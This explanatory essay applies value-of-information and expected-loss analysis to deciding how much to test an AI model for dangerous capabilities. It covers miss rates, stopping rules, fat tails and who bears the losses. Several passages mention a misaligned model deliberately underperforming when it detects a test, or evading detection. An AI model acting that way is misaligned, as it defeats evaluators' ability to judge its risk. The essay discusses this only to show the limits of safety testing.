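# Deciding how much to test an AI model when a missed danger could be catastrophic and its probability is unknown

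## How the worth of a safety test is calculated

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for estimating how much it is worth to learn something before making a choice. It can help an oil company decide how much to spend on surveys before drilling, or a doctor decide whether to order another scan before operating. An AI developer faces the same kind of choice when deciding how thoroughly to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. By this method, the developer should keep testing as long as each further test lowers the expected loss by more than the test costs. Decision theorists and philosophers disagree about whether that advice still holds when the loss could be a catastrophe and nobody knows how likely it is.

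### Evaluations and their two errors

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Before a release, testers might have the model look for security holes in software or try to manipulate volunteers in a controlled setting, then compare its performance with a level the developer has already decided to treat as dangerous. The results often go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such arguments often depend on the assumption that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it.

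A test can produce a false negative, in which a dangerous model passes, or a false positive, in which a safe model fails. The miss rate, β, is the probability that a dangerous model passes, and the false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that a safe model fails. False positives can arise because testers measure a stand-in for the real danger, and a model that solves a laboratory exercise may be unable to do the messier real task it represents.

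False negatives have a more troubling source. A model that performs a task can certainly do it, but when a model fails, testers know only that they did not get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and supporting software through which a model acts), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might underperform on purpose if it could tell it was being tested.

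Reducing these errors takes money and time. Each extra attempt uses computing power and the time of the people who check the results. Stronger elicitation, a more determined effort to draw out what the model can do, requires skilled engineers to build scaffolding or train the model further on the dangerous task. Independent testers, who have less reason than the developer to want a pass, need secure access to the model and time to learn how it works. Testing also delays the benefits of releasing the model.

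### An invented example

Suppose a developer can either release a trained model or hold it back. The model is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that releasing it would cause a catastrophic loss. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B = 1, and releasing a dangerous one brings a loss L = 1,000 in the same units. Before any further testing, the developer puts the probability p that the model is dangerous at 1%. None of these figures is an estimate for any real model.

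| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. Holding it back has a value of 0. The developer should therefore hold the model back, even though it is 99% likely to be safe.

Without further testing, releasing the model is better than holding it when (1 − p)B > pL, or equivalently when p is below the break-even probability, B/(B + L). Here the break-even probability is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer's estimate of 1% is about ten times higher, so the default action, meaning the best choice without further testing, is to hold the model. The rest of the calculation depends on whether the developer's initial estimate is above or below the break-even probability.

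The 1% is a judgement, and the method has always relied on judgements. Howard Raiffa, one of its founders, worked with students who collected probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. Raiffa recalled in *Decision Analysis* (2002) that these experts tended to be overconfident, giving ranges that should have contained the true value half the time but did so only about a third of the time. Raiffa answered the complaint that nobody should build a logical structure on such poor inputs by quoting the statistician Jimmy Savage: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

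### What a perfect test is worth

Raiffa taught his business students to draw a problem like this as a tree with four steps. The developer picks a test, sees the result, releases the model or holds it back, and finally learns whether it is dangerous. The developer solves the tree by working backwards, first deciding what to do after each possible result and then whether the test is worth running.

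A test that never errs shows that the model is safe in 99 cases out of 100, and in each of these the developer releases it and gains 1. In the remaining case the developer holds the model back and gains nothing, so the average gain is 0.99. Without the test, the developer would have held the model back every time and gained 0, so the perfect test is worth 0.99.

If p were 0.01%, well below the break-even point, the developer would release without testing. A perfect test would then be valuable because it would stop the rare catastrophe, which is worth pL, or 0.1. Across both cases, the value of a perfect test is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives the general formula for engineers who plan flood defences. The value is the average payoff of someone who always learns the true state before choosing, minus the best average payoff available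 to someone who must choose without knowing it.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) brought the idea into applied statistics. It defined the expected value of perfect information and the value of the imperfect information that a real sample provides. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee, and worked out the largest fee worth paying. No real experiment on that quantity can be worth more than this fee, because no experiment can provide more than certainty about it. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers measure real ones.

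No programme of tests on this model can be worth more than 0.99, just under the whole benefit of releasing a safe model, so that is the most the developer can justify spending on testing. This limit stays the same if L, the loss from a catastrophe, rises from a thousand to a million, because a developer who would hold the model back by default already avoids the catastrophe. Testing can add only the chance to release a safe model with good reason.

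### What a real test is worth

Suppose the test has a false-alarm rate α of 10% and a miss rate β of 5%. The developer releases the model if it passes and holds it if it fails. There are four possible outcomes, because the model can be safe or dangerous and can pass or fail.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes, developer releases it | 0.8910 | +1 | +0.891 |
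| Safe model fails, developer holds it | 0.0990 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous model passes, developer releases it | 0.0005 | −1,000 | −0.5 |
| Dangerous model fails, developer holds it | 0.0095 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.391, which is the value of the test because the default of holding is worth 0. The formula for this value is (1 − p)(1 − α)B − pβL, the expected benefit from safe models that pass minus the expected loss from dangerous ones that pass.

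Each percentage point added to the miss rate β lowers the value of the test to the developer by 0.1, while each point added to the false-alarm rate α lowers it by about 0.01. Halving β to 2.5% would raise the value from 0.39 to 0.64, whereas halving α would raise it only to 0.44. The test becomes worthless when the expected loss from missed dangers equals the gain from safe releases, which happens when β reaches 0.891/10, or about 8.9%. This tolerable miss rate follows from p, B and L, and is inversely proportional to L. A miss rate of 5% isn't good enough just because statisticians often use that number. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that their colleagues treated .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" instead of considering the consequences of each error.

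Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of getting information from its value and call the result the net gain of sampling. They show that choosing the test with the largest net gain is the same as maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to the decision-maker). The costs of testing and the consequences of release must be measured in the same unit, but this could be something other than money, such as the number of patients cured. If each attempt costs a fraction c of B, then n attempts cost nc, and a test worth 0.39 is worth running only if nc is below 0.39.

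They also give a rule for when to stop looking for a better test. Once the developer has chosen a test, the extra cost of a stronger one should never exceed the value of removing the remaining expected error. In the example, that error is 0.599, the difference in value between a perfect test (0.99) and the chosen one (0.391). Wrongly holding back safe models accounts for 0.099 of it, and missing dangers accounts for 0.5.

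### When a test is worth nothing

A test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the decision-maker does.

The 8.9% limit on the miss rate follows from this rule. If β is 5%, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.056%, which is below the break-even point, so the developer releases the model. If β is 10%, a pass lowers the probability only to about 0.11%, which is slightly above the break-even point. The developer would then hold the model whether it passed or failed, and might as well skip the test, even though a pass cuts the estimated probability of danger to about a ninth of what it was.

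The same thing can happen when p is low enough that the default is to release. Suppose p is 0.01% and the developer runs the original test, with its 10% false-alarm rate. A fail would raise the probability of danger more than ninefold, but only to 0.095%, which is just short of break-even. A developer who trusted these figures would release the model anyway.

The worth of information differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Howard made this point against attempts to guide decisions with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Knowing its own cost in advance would add about 0.01 to that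 profit, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add about 0.28. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, yet learning it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract.

On average, free information never makes a decision worse. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, traces the argument from Frank Ramsey and Savage through Raiffa and Schlaifer to the statistician I. J. Good, who gave a concise proof in 1967. Good assumes that the decision-maker will update beliefs by the rules of probability, keep the same preferences, and take the best action once the result is in. The last assumption can fail in AI testing. A developer that would release a failing model anyway, because a rival is about to launch, gains nothing from the test, however accurate.

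The result can also fail when other people react. In one game that Wheeler describes, two players each get a payoff of 2 when neither has a certain piece of information. If one learns it and the other knows this, the better-informed player gets at most 1.5, because the other now plays differently. The running example omits this effect because it doesn't include rivals or regulators.

### Three objections

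The calculation requires estimates of the size of the loss and the probability of the danger, and critics doubt that either estimate can be reliable enough. Some of them would use a different rule, such as limiting the worst possible regret or requiring evidence of safety first.

One objection is that the loss may have no bound. If the worst outcomes are large enough, or become rarer slowly enough as they grow, the expected loss has no finite value, so there is no number to use for L in the formula.

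Another problem is that once L is large enough, a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of being real can determine the decision, and many people think such remote possibilities should not.

The remaining objection is that nobody can give the probability at all, because experts may disagree even about which outcomes are possible. Doss-Gollin describes this condition as deep uncertainty. A developer might then be able to give only a range for p, and if that range runs from below 0.1% to above it, the calculation no longer yields a single default action.

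## The case that expected loss still settles how much to test

Defenders of the expected-loss calculation concede that p and L are rough judgements, but they argue that the calculation still works when L is catastrophic. In their view, an enormous loss makes it wrong to release an untested model, but the value of testing stays finite, and a careful developer should run only modestly more tests.

### A huge loss changes the default

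The formula for the value of a perfect test, the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B, shows why. Suppose B is 1 and p is 1%. At L = 10 the developer would release the model if it could not test, so a perfect test is worth the expected loss it prevents, which is 0.1. The value rises to 0.5 at L = 50 and 0.99 at L = 99. Beyond that point the developer would hold the model instead, and the value stays at 0.99 however large L becomes. Because 1 − p cannot exceed 1, no test is worth more than B, for any p and any L.

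Someone who multiplied the loss L by the chance of a missed danger, but ignored the option of withholding the model, would conclude that almost any amount of testing was justified.

The bound therefore holds only if the developer has a safe action to fall back on and is willing to take it. Suppose commercial pressure would lead the developer to release the model untested. The expected result without the test is then −9.01, and the test from the earlier example raises it to 0.391, an improvement of about 9.4. A decision theorist would credit 9.01 of that improvement to holding the model back, which the developer could have done without the test, and only 0.391 to the test itself. That distinction may matter little to a public that expects the developer would otherwise release the model.

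### Why free evidence cannot hurt on average

The bound limits how much a test can be worth, and Good's 1967 theorem shows that this worth can't be less than zero. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each follows correctly from its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

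The test from the earlier example illustrates the proof. The table splits the expected value of each action according to the test result.

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +0.391 | −9.401 | −9.01 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | +0.391 | 0 | +0.391 |

1. Without the test, the developer has to choose one row and accept both of its columns. The better row is to hold back, with a total of 0.
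2. With the test, the developer sees which column applies before choosing, and so can release after a pass and hold after a fail. The total is 0.391.
3. Choosing column by column can never give a lower total than choosing a single row, because the developer could always pick the same row in both columns.
4. The two totals are equal only when the same action is best in every column, and then the test changes nothing.

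Wheeler quotes Savage's version of the third step, that "the person is free to ignore the observation." In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz states the general inequality that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

These steps hold however large the numbers are, provided they are finite. If L rises to 1,000,000, releasing after a pass has an expected value of about −499, so holding is best in both columns and the test's value is 0, which is still not negative.

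Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes several assumptions of Good's proof explicit. The developer must have one precise prior, because the theorem can fail for someone who has only a range of probabilities. Good also assumes that the developer will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, adds that the developer must be certain in advance that they will update this way. The test must not change the thing tested. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. An AI test that itself did harm would break the same assumption. Finally, the evidence has to be free.

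Some supporters of expected utility use the theorem to argue against rival theories. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who observe that Bayesian decision theory with a single prior is the only theory they know of under which people never pay to avoid free data. They leave open whether a theory of rational choice ought to meet that requirement. Neth thinks the argument is weaker than its users suppose, because people who maximize expected utility can also have reason to refuse free evidence if they doubt that they will update correctly. That reply weakens the case against the rival theories, but the theorem still holds for a developer who commits in advance to a rule for acting on each result.

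### How the number of attempts grows

Because tests cost money, the developer needs to know when to stop. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of revealing the danger in a dangerous model, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that a dangerous model passes n attempts is then β = (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, β falls to 7.7% after 50 attempts and 0.6% after 100. Suppose also that the testers check every alarm, which keeps the false-alarm rate of the whole programme at 10%. If each attempt instead had its own 1% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, 167 attempts would fail about 81% of safe models.

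Before the next attempt, the expected loss from a missed danger is pL(1 − q)^n. The next attempt removes a fraction q of it, so it is worth running as long as

pL(1 − q)^n × q > c,

where c is the cost of an attempt. Solving for n gives a best number of attempts of roughly ln(pLq/c) divided by −ln(1 − q). L appears only inside a logarithm, so each tenfold rise in L adds the same number of attempts, about 45 here. With c = 0.0001, the results are as follows.

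| Loss L | Fewest attempts that could justify release | Best number of attempts | Cost of those attempts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 167 | 0.017 | 0.872 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 211 | 0.021 | 0.868 |
| 100,000 | 137 | 256 | 0.026 | 0.863 |
| 1,000,000 | 182 | 301 | 0.030 | 0.859 |

If the possible loss is a thousand times larger, the developer should make 134 more attempts, which together use up a little over 1% of the benefit of release. The expected loss remaining at the best stopping point is about 0.002 in every row, because the developer tests until another attempt would use up more benefit than the expected loss it would remove.

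The defenders' best answer to uncertainty about L, which follows from this table, is that a developer who cannot tell whether L is a thousand or a million should run 301 attempts. If L turns out to be a thousand, the extra attempts have wasted 0.013. If the developer stops at 167 and L is a million, the remaining expected loss is 1.9, more than the whole benefit of releasing. The same reasoning applies to p, because the rule uses only the product pL. Overestimating p or L tenfold adds 45 attempts.

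Ecologists have used the same reasoning to decide when to stop searching for an invasive plant that may have died out. Surveyors can miss plants, and seeds can survive in the soil, so nobody can be sure the species has gone. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, criticise declaring success at an arbitrary 1% or 5% level of confidence, and instead calculate how many years of surveys without a sighting would minimise the net expected cost.

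The first attempts in a programme may be worth nothing by themselves. At L = 1,000, the developer would still hold the model after fewer than 48 clean attempts, because the probability of danger would remain above the break-even point. A developer who judged each attempt separately would never start, so the programme has to be valued as a whole. Radner and Stiglitz described this initial lack of value in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that it depends on how one measures the amount of information and on how well the decision-maker chooses the test. A test with a small chance of settling the question completely has some value from the start, unlike a long series of weak, identical attempts.

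Cheap tests can still be worth running first if they help the developer decide whether to run expensive ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing the information an evaluation provides against its burden, and suggests starting with methods such as multiple-choice questions. If a model fails these, that may be enough to rule out elevated risk.

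The detection rate q affects how much testing is needed far more than the size of the loss L does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies an expected-loss rule to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It considers a regulator who treats an unsafe deployment as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model would show the harm in one attempt out of a hundred, the regulator needs at least 915 attempts without a failure. At one in a thousand the number is 9,204, and at one in ten thousand it is 92,097. According to the paper, existing practice can comfortably reach the first of these figures but not the last. Because the number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of L, it can stay manageable even when the loss is catastrophic, but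 only if q is reasonably high, and the developer also has to know what q is.

### Dangers that repetition cannot find

The formula β = (1 − q)^n implies that enough attempts will find any danger. Suppose instead that 1% of dangerous models would pass the test however often the developer repeated it, perhaps because the testers lack the right tools. The miss rate then falls towards 1% but never below it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns against using a simple model to conclude that a large enough test set can make harm arbitrarily small, since an AI might cause harm in ways that bypass detection or might know for certain when it is in deployment.

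At L = 1,000 an undetectable share of 1% is tolerable. It leaves an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.1 that further attempts cannot reduce, which lowers the net value of the testing programme from 0.87 to about 0.77. But this remaining loss grows in proportion to L, not logarithmically. It equals the expected benefit from safe models that pass, 0.891, when L is 0.891/(0.01 × 0.01), or about 8,900 times B. Allowing for the cost of the attempts lowers this limit to about 8,700 times B, above which no amount of this kind of testing justifies release.

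As L grows, the best number of attempts therefore rises slowly to a little over 200, then drops to zero at a loss of about 8,700. From that point on, the developer should hold the model without paying for tests, because no result could make release worthwhile. At L = 1,000,000, a pass could justify release only if the undetectable share were below about 0.009%, or one dangerous model in 11,000.

A defender would say that this is the calculation working properly, because the developer can use it to decide what to buy. At L = 1,000, doubling the number of attempts from 167 to 334 would reduce expected loss by at most 0.002. Halving the undetectable share would reduce it by 0.05, as much as 500 attempts cost. The abilities that better tools brought out in GPT-4 Turbo suggest that spending on tools could reduce this share. But the developer can't estimate the share from clean results on the original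 test, because a dangerous model that would always pass looks exactly like a safe one. At high L the decision depends on that share, so the developer needs another way to estimate it.

### An expected-utility calculation for existential risk

The fullest application of this reasoning to AI concerns spending on safety in general. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go towards reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones's benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high.

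In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety. A single extinction risk of 1% arrives after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, a conventional figure among American agencies and about 180 times annual consumption per person. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The person increases safety spending until the expected future life gained from the last dollar is worth no more than the consumption given up.

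Jones calculates that safety should receive 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
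| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, equal in size to the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

Jones assumes that the removable risk shrinks exponentially as spending rises, just as β shrinks with n, and that part of the risk never goes away. Optimal spending therefore grows more slowly than the stakes. When the risk quadruples from 0.5% to 2%, optimal spending slightly less than triples.

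The result depends on the high value of life. After ten years, and with discounting, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, and 0.5% of that is 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones shows that the best spending is zero when this figure, multiplied by the effectiveness of spending and the number of years, is less than 1. In the baseline the product is 3. If the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were five times less effective, the product would fall below 1 and the best spending would be zero.

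Jones handles uncertainty about these inputs by drawing them at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is zero in about a third of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones thinks spending should be far higher than it is now, at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

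Jones gets 8.1% by finding, in each draw, the best spending for someone who already knows the risk and how well money reduces it, and then averaging the results. A government has to choose one amount before it knows either, and the best single amount may differ from that average. The 0% to 2% range for the risk is also Jones's own choice. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and raising the top of his range to 10% increases average spending to 20.7%. The calculation strongly supports spending well above zero unless the risk is tiny or money cannot reduce it, but it gives much weaker support for any particular percentage.

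It also differs from the testing decision because Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead. Nobody in the model can hold the technology back, so the bound of B does not apply, which is why spending can reach a sixth of national income. If society could stop, the half of the risk that money cannot remove would count against continuing at all, as the undetectable share does in the testing example.

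The later *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) avoids putting a price on catastrophe. The regulator in its model limits how much service an AI company's customers may lose and how much new capabilities may be delayed, then minimises the probability of catastrophe within those limits. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that probability from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The same rule determines in both scenarios whether customers or research on stronger models should give up the computing power. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgements, but the result supports the claim, made by defenders of expected loss, that people who disagree widely about the probability can sometimes agree on what to do.

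### Whose benefit and whose loss

Critics also object that the benefit B is as uncertain as the loss L, but this hardly affects the number of attempts, because the stopping rule compares the expected loss removed with the cost of an attempt, neither of which includes B. B matters when the developer decides whether to release, and there the formula uses only the average benefit from models that turn out to be safe. With L = 1,000, an undetectable share of 1% and the cost of testing unchanged, that average could fall from 1 to about 0.13 before holding the model back became the better choice.

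The complaint is stronger when the stakes are higher. The limit of 8,900 is a ratio of L to B, so two people who agree about the danger but differ tenfold about the benefit can reach opposite decisions. The benefit might also be lives saved. In 2024, Jones found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

A harder problem is that the developer chooses the tests while the public bears most of the loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public 1,000 but the developer only 50, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If it counted only its own loss, the developer would stop after 108 attempts instead of 167. It would save 0.006 in testing costs, but the public's remaining expected loss would rise twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.04. If the public's loss were 20,000 and 1% of dangerous models were undetectable, the public would want the model held back no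 matter how many attempts came back clean, and the developer would still release it.

Good's theorem does not guarantee that a free test benefits the public here. Neth notes that Good showed in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before acting. In the running example, if p rises to 3% and the developer's loss stays at 50, the developer holds the model without a test, because 3% is above its break-even probability of about 2%. If the developer gets the original test for free, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 0.17% and the developer releases the model. The test raises the developer's expected gain from 0 to 0.80, but it lowers the public's expected result from 0 to −0.63, because the public loses 1,000 if the model is dangerous.

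Defenders of the calculation reply that the developer is using the wrong value of L. Jones writes that AI companies impose huge costs on others and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. He told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race even though all would be better off slowing down. In the example, a regulator who used the public's loss to decide on release would hold the model even after a pass, since 0.17% is still above the public's break-even probability of 0.1%, so the free test would do the public no harm.

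## The objection that the expected loss has no finite value

Under the stopping rule in the last section, the amount of testing grew only logarithmically with the loss L, but the developer had to know the detection rate q and put a figure on L. If the developer has only a range of possible values for each, the expected loss averaged over those values may not be finite. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument for climate change, and much of the same mathematics applies to AI testing.

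### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much people should give up now to protect those living about two centuries from now, when warming could do small or ruinous damage. He called his answer the dismal theorem.

He sets today's consumption at 1 and describes the future by the logarithm of consumption after climate damage. At 0, people consume as much as they do today; at −1, about 37% as much; and at −7, about a thousandth as much. This logarithm equals an average plus s times a random shock, where s is a scale that determines how far outcomes can stray from the average. In the climate case, s plays much the same role as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If people knew s and the shocks followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), the calculation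 would give a finite answer.

But people don't know s. They start with a prior in which the probability of a large s shrinks as a power of s, and they update it on n observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of n scientific studies. To predict the future, they must then average over every value of s that is still possible given the evidence. Most of these values are moderate, but the few large ones account for almost all the probability of outcomes far from the centre.

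The average of many bell curves of different widths is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) defines a fat tail as one in which probability eventually declines as a power of the size of the event. A normal distribution's tail declines faster than exponentially. The probability of falling more than six standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution is about one in a billion, while the probability of falling below the matching point of a Student-t distribution based on ten or so observations is about one in 15,000.

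Finally, Weitzman represents how much people mind being poor with a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a risk-aversion coefficient η of 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. As the logarithm of consumption falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

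Strictly, it is the amount people would pay today, per unit, for a tiny guaranteed addition to future consumption that becomes infinite. Weitzman uses this amount as a stand-in for willingness to pay to avoid the risk, which in the limit would take up all of output. The result does not require the shocks to be normally distributed. Even if the shocks have a firm worst case, multiplying it by an unknown s leaves the product with no upper bound.

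### Why experience cannot settle the tail

The theorem holds for any finite number of observations. Weitzman's explanation is that people learn mainly about ordinary outcomes from evidence, because extreme ones are too rare to appear in the record. Their beliefs about the extremes therefore come largely from their subjective priors. Conte and Kelly add that with a fat tail, even the worst event so far is a poor guide to the size of the next record. New records in the 100-metre dash are close to the old ones, but the second most damaging American hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third.

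Evidence still helps if people fix a limit on how bad things can get, because enough of it will bring the calculated expected loss as close as they like to the correct value. But for any fixed amount of evidence, raising that limit can make the calculated loss as large as they like. Weitzman concludes that people should not ignore a tiny probability merely because the estimate is vague. Other things being equal, a vaguer estimate of the tail makes the expected loss larger.

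Weitzman does not think this matters equally for every danger. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a large impact is very small and nearly known. With genetically modified crops, natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which gives some reason to doubt that an artificial one would overrun wild species. Nobody has ever warmed a planet this fast, so we have neither kind of reassurance about climate change. He lists "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes that may deserve the same analysis, although in 2009 he judged climate change the most worrying.

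### An unknown detection rate

A tester who doesn't know q faces a similar problem. In the last section, q was 5%, and the chance that a dangerous model passed n attempts was (1 − q)^n. Suppose instead that the developer considers every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. The miss rate is then the average of (1 − q)^n over all those values:

β = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1).

After 100 clean attempts β is about 1%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%. If q were known to be 5%, β after 1,000 attempts would be less than one in 10²². The assumption that all values of q are equally likely is generous, since it implies that half of all dangerous models would show the danger in at least half of attempts. The average still falls slowly, because testing soon catches the models with a high q and leaves those with a low q. After n clean attempts, the next one catches only a fraction 1/(n + 2) of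 the remaining dangerous models, whereas with a known q every attempt would catch the same fraction.

Another attempt is worth running as long as the expected loss it removes exceeds its cost:

pL / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) > c.

The best number of attempts is therefore close to the square root of pL/c. If p stays at 1% and c at 0.0001, as before, a hundredfold rise in L multiplies the best number of attempts by about ten. The net value below is the benefit from safe models that pass (0.891) minus the cost of testing and the remaining expected loss.

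| Loss L | Best number of attempts, q known to be 5% | Best number of attempts, q unknown | Cost of testing, q unknown | Remaining expected loss, q unknown | Net value, q unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 315 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.828 |
| 10,000 | 211 | 999 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.691 |
| 100,000 | 256 | 3,161 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.259 |
| 1,000,000 | 301 | 9,999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.109 |

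At L = 1,000, the developer's ignorance of q roughly doubles the testing but lowers the net value only from 0.872 to 0.828. At L = 1,000,000, the testing alone would use up more than the expected benefit of release, so the developer should hold the model without testing it. This becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds about 198,000 times B.

That limit depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on values of q near 0 and near 1. With this prior, the miss rate falls roughly as 1/√(πn), and the switch comes at a loss of only about 5,700. Two developers who both claim to know nothing about q could therefore reach opposite decisions at L = 10,000, and a long run of clean results would do little to settle their disagreement.

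The expected loss in this example is finite because L is fixed. The example reproduces the part of Weitzman's argument in which averaging over an unknown quantity turns an exponential decline into a power-law decline. If L were also so uncertain that its average was infinite, the expected loss would be infinite at any miss rate above zero. The developer would then have to hold the model whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

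### How low a failure rate testing can show

Clean test results can put an upper bound on the failure rate without a prior. If each trial produces a failure with probability r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a tester who has seen no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

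After 315 clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of just under 1% on the failure rate. After 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000, but a model with that failure rate would still fail about 300 times in a million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The second assumption would be false for a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

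Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft software. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, showed that a tester who starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving the same period again. To expect a billion hours without failure, the tester would need to have already seen roughly a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only for someone who was almost convinced beforehand.

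The example with unknown q has the same property. A dangerous model that has passed 315 attempts has an even chance of passing another 316.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year using classical statistics, and examined the usual ways around it. Running many copies of a program at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Engineers can also write several versions of the program and arrange them so that a disaster requires all of them to fail together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently, and checking that takes as much testing as checking the whole system. The same difficulty arises when a developer combines several AI evaluations. Two tests that each miss 5% of dangerous models together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, and as many as 5% if they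 have the same blind spot.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites the aviation target but warns against adopting it for AI, which lacks long accident records, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions of use. Because a general-purpose model can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance. Navaie proposes requiring stricter evidence for a safety claim as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse, without setting a fixed numerical threshold.

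### Whether ruin can be infinitely bad

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepts that extreme events can dominate a decision but thinks the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that people should pay almost anything to avoid the smallest chance of it. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, people should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds this absurd and would treat the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

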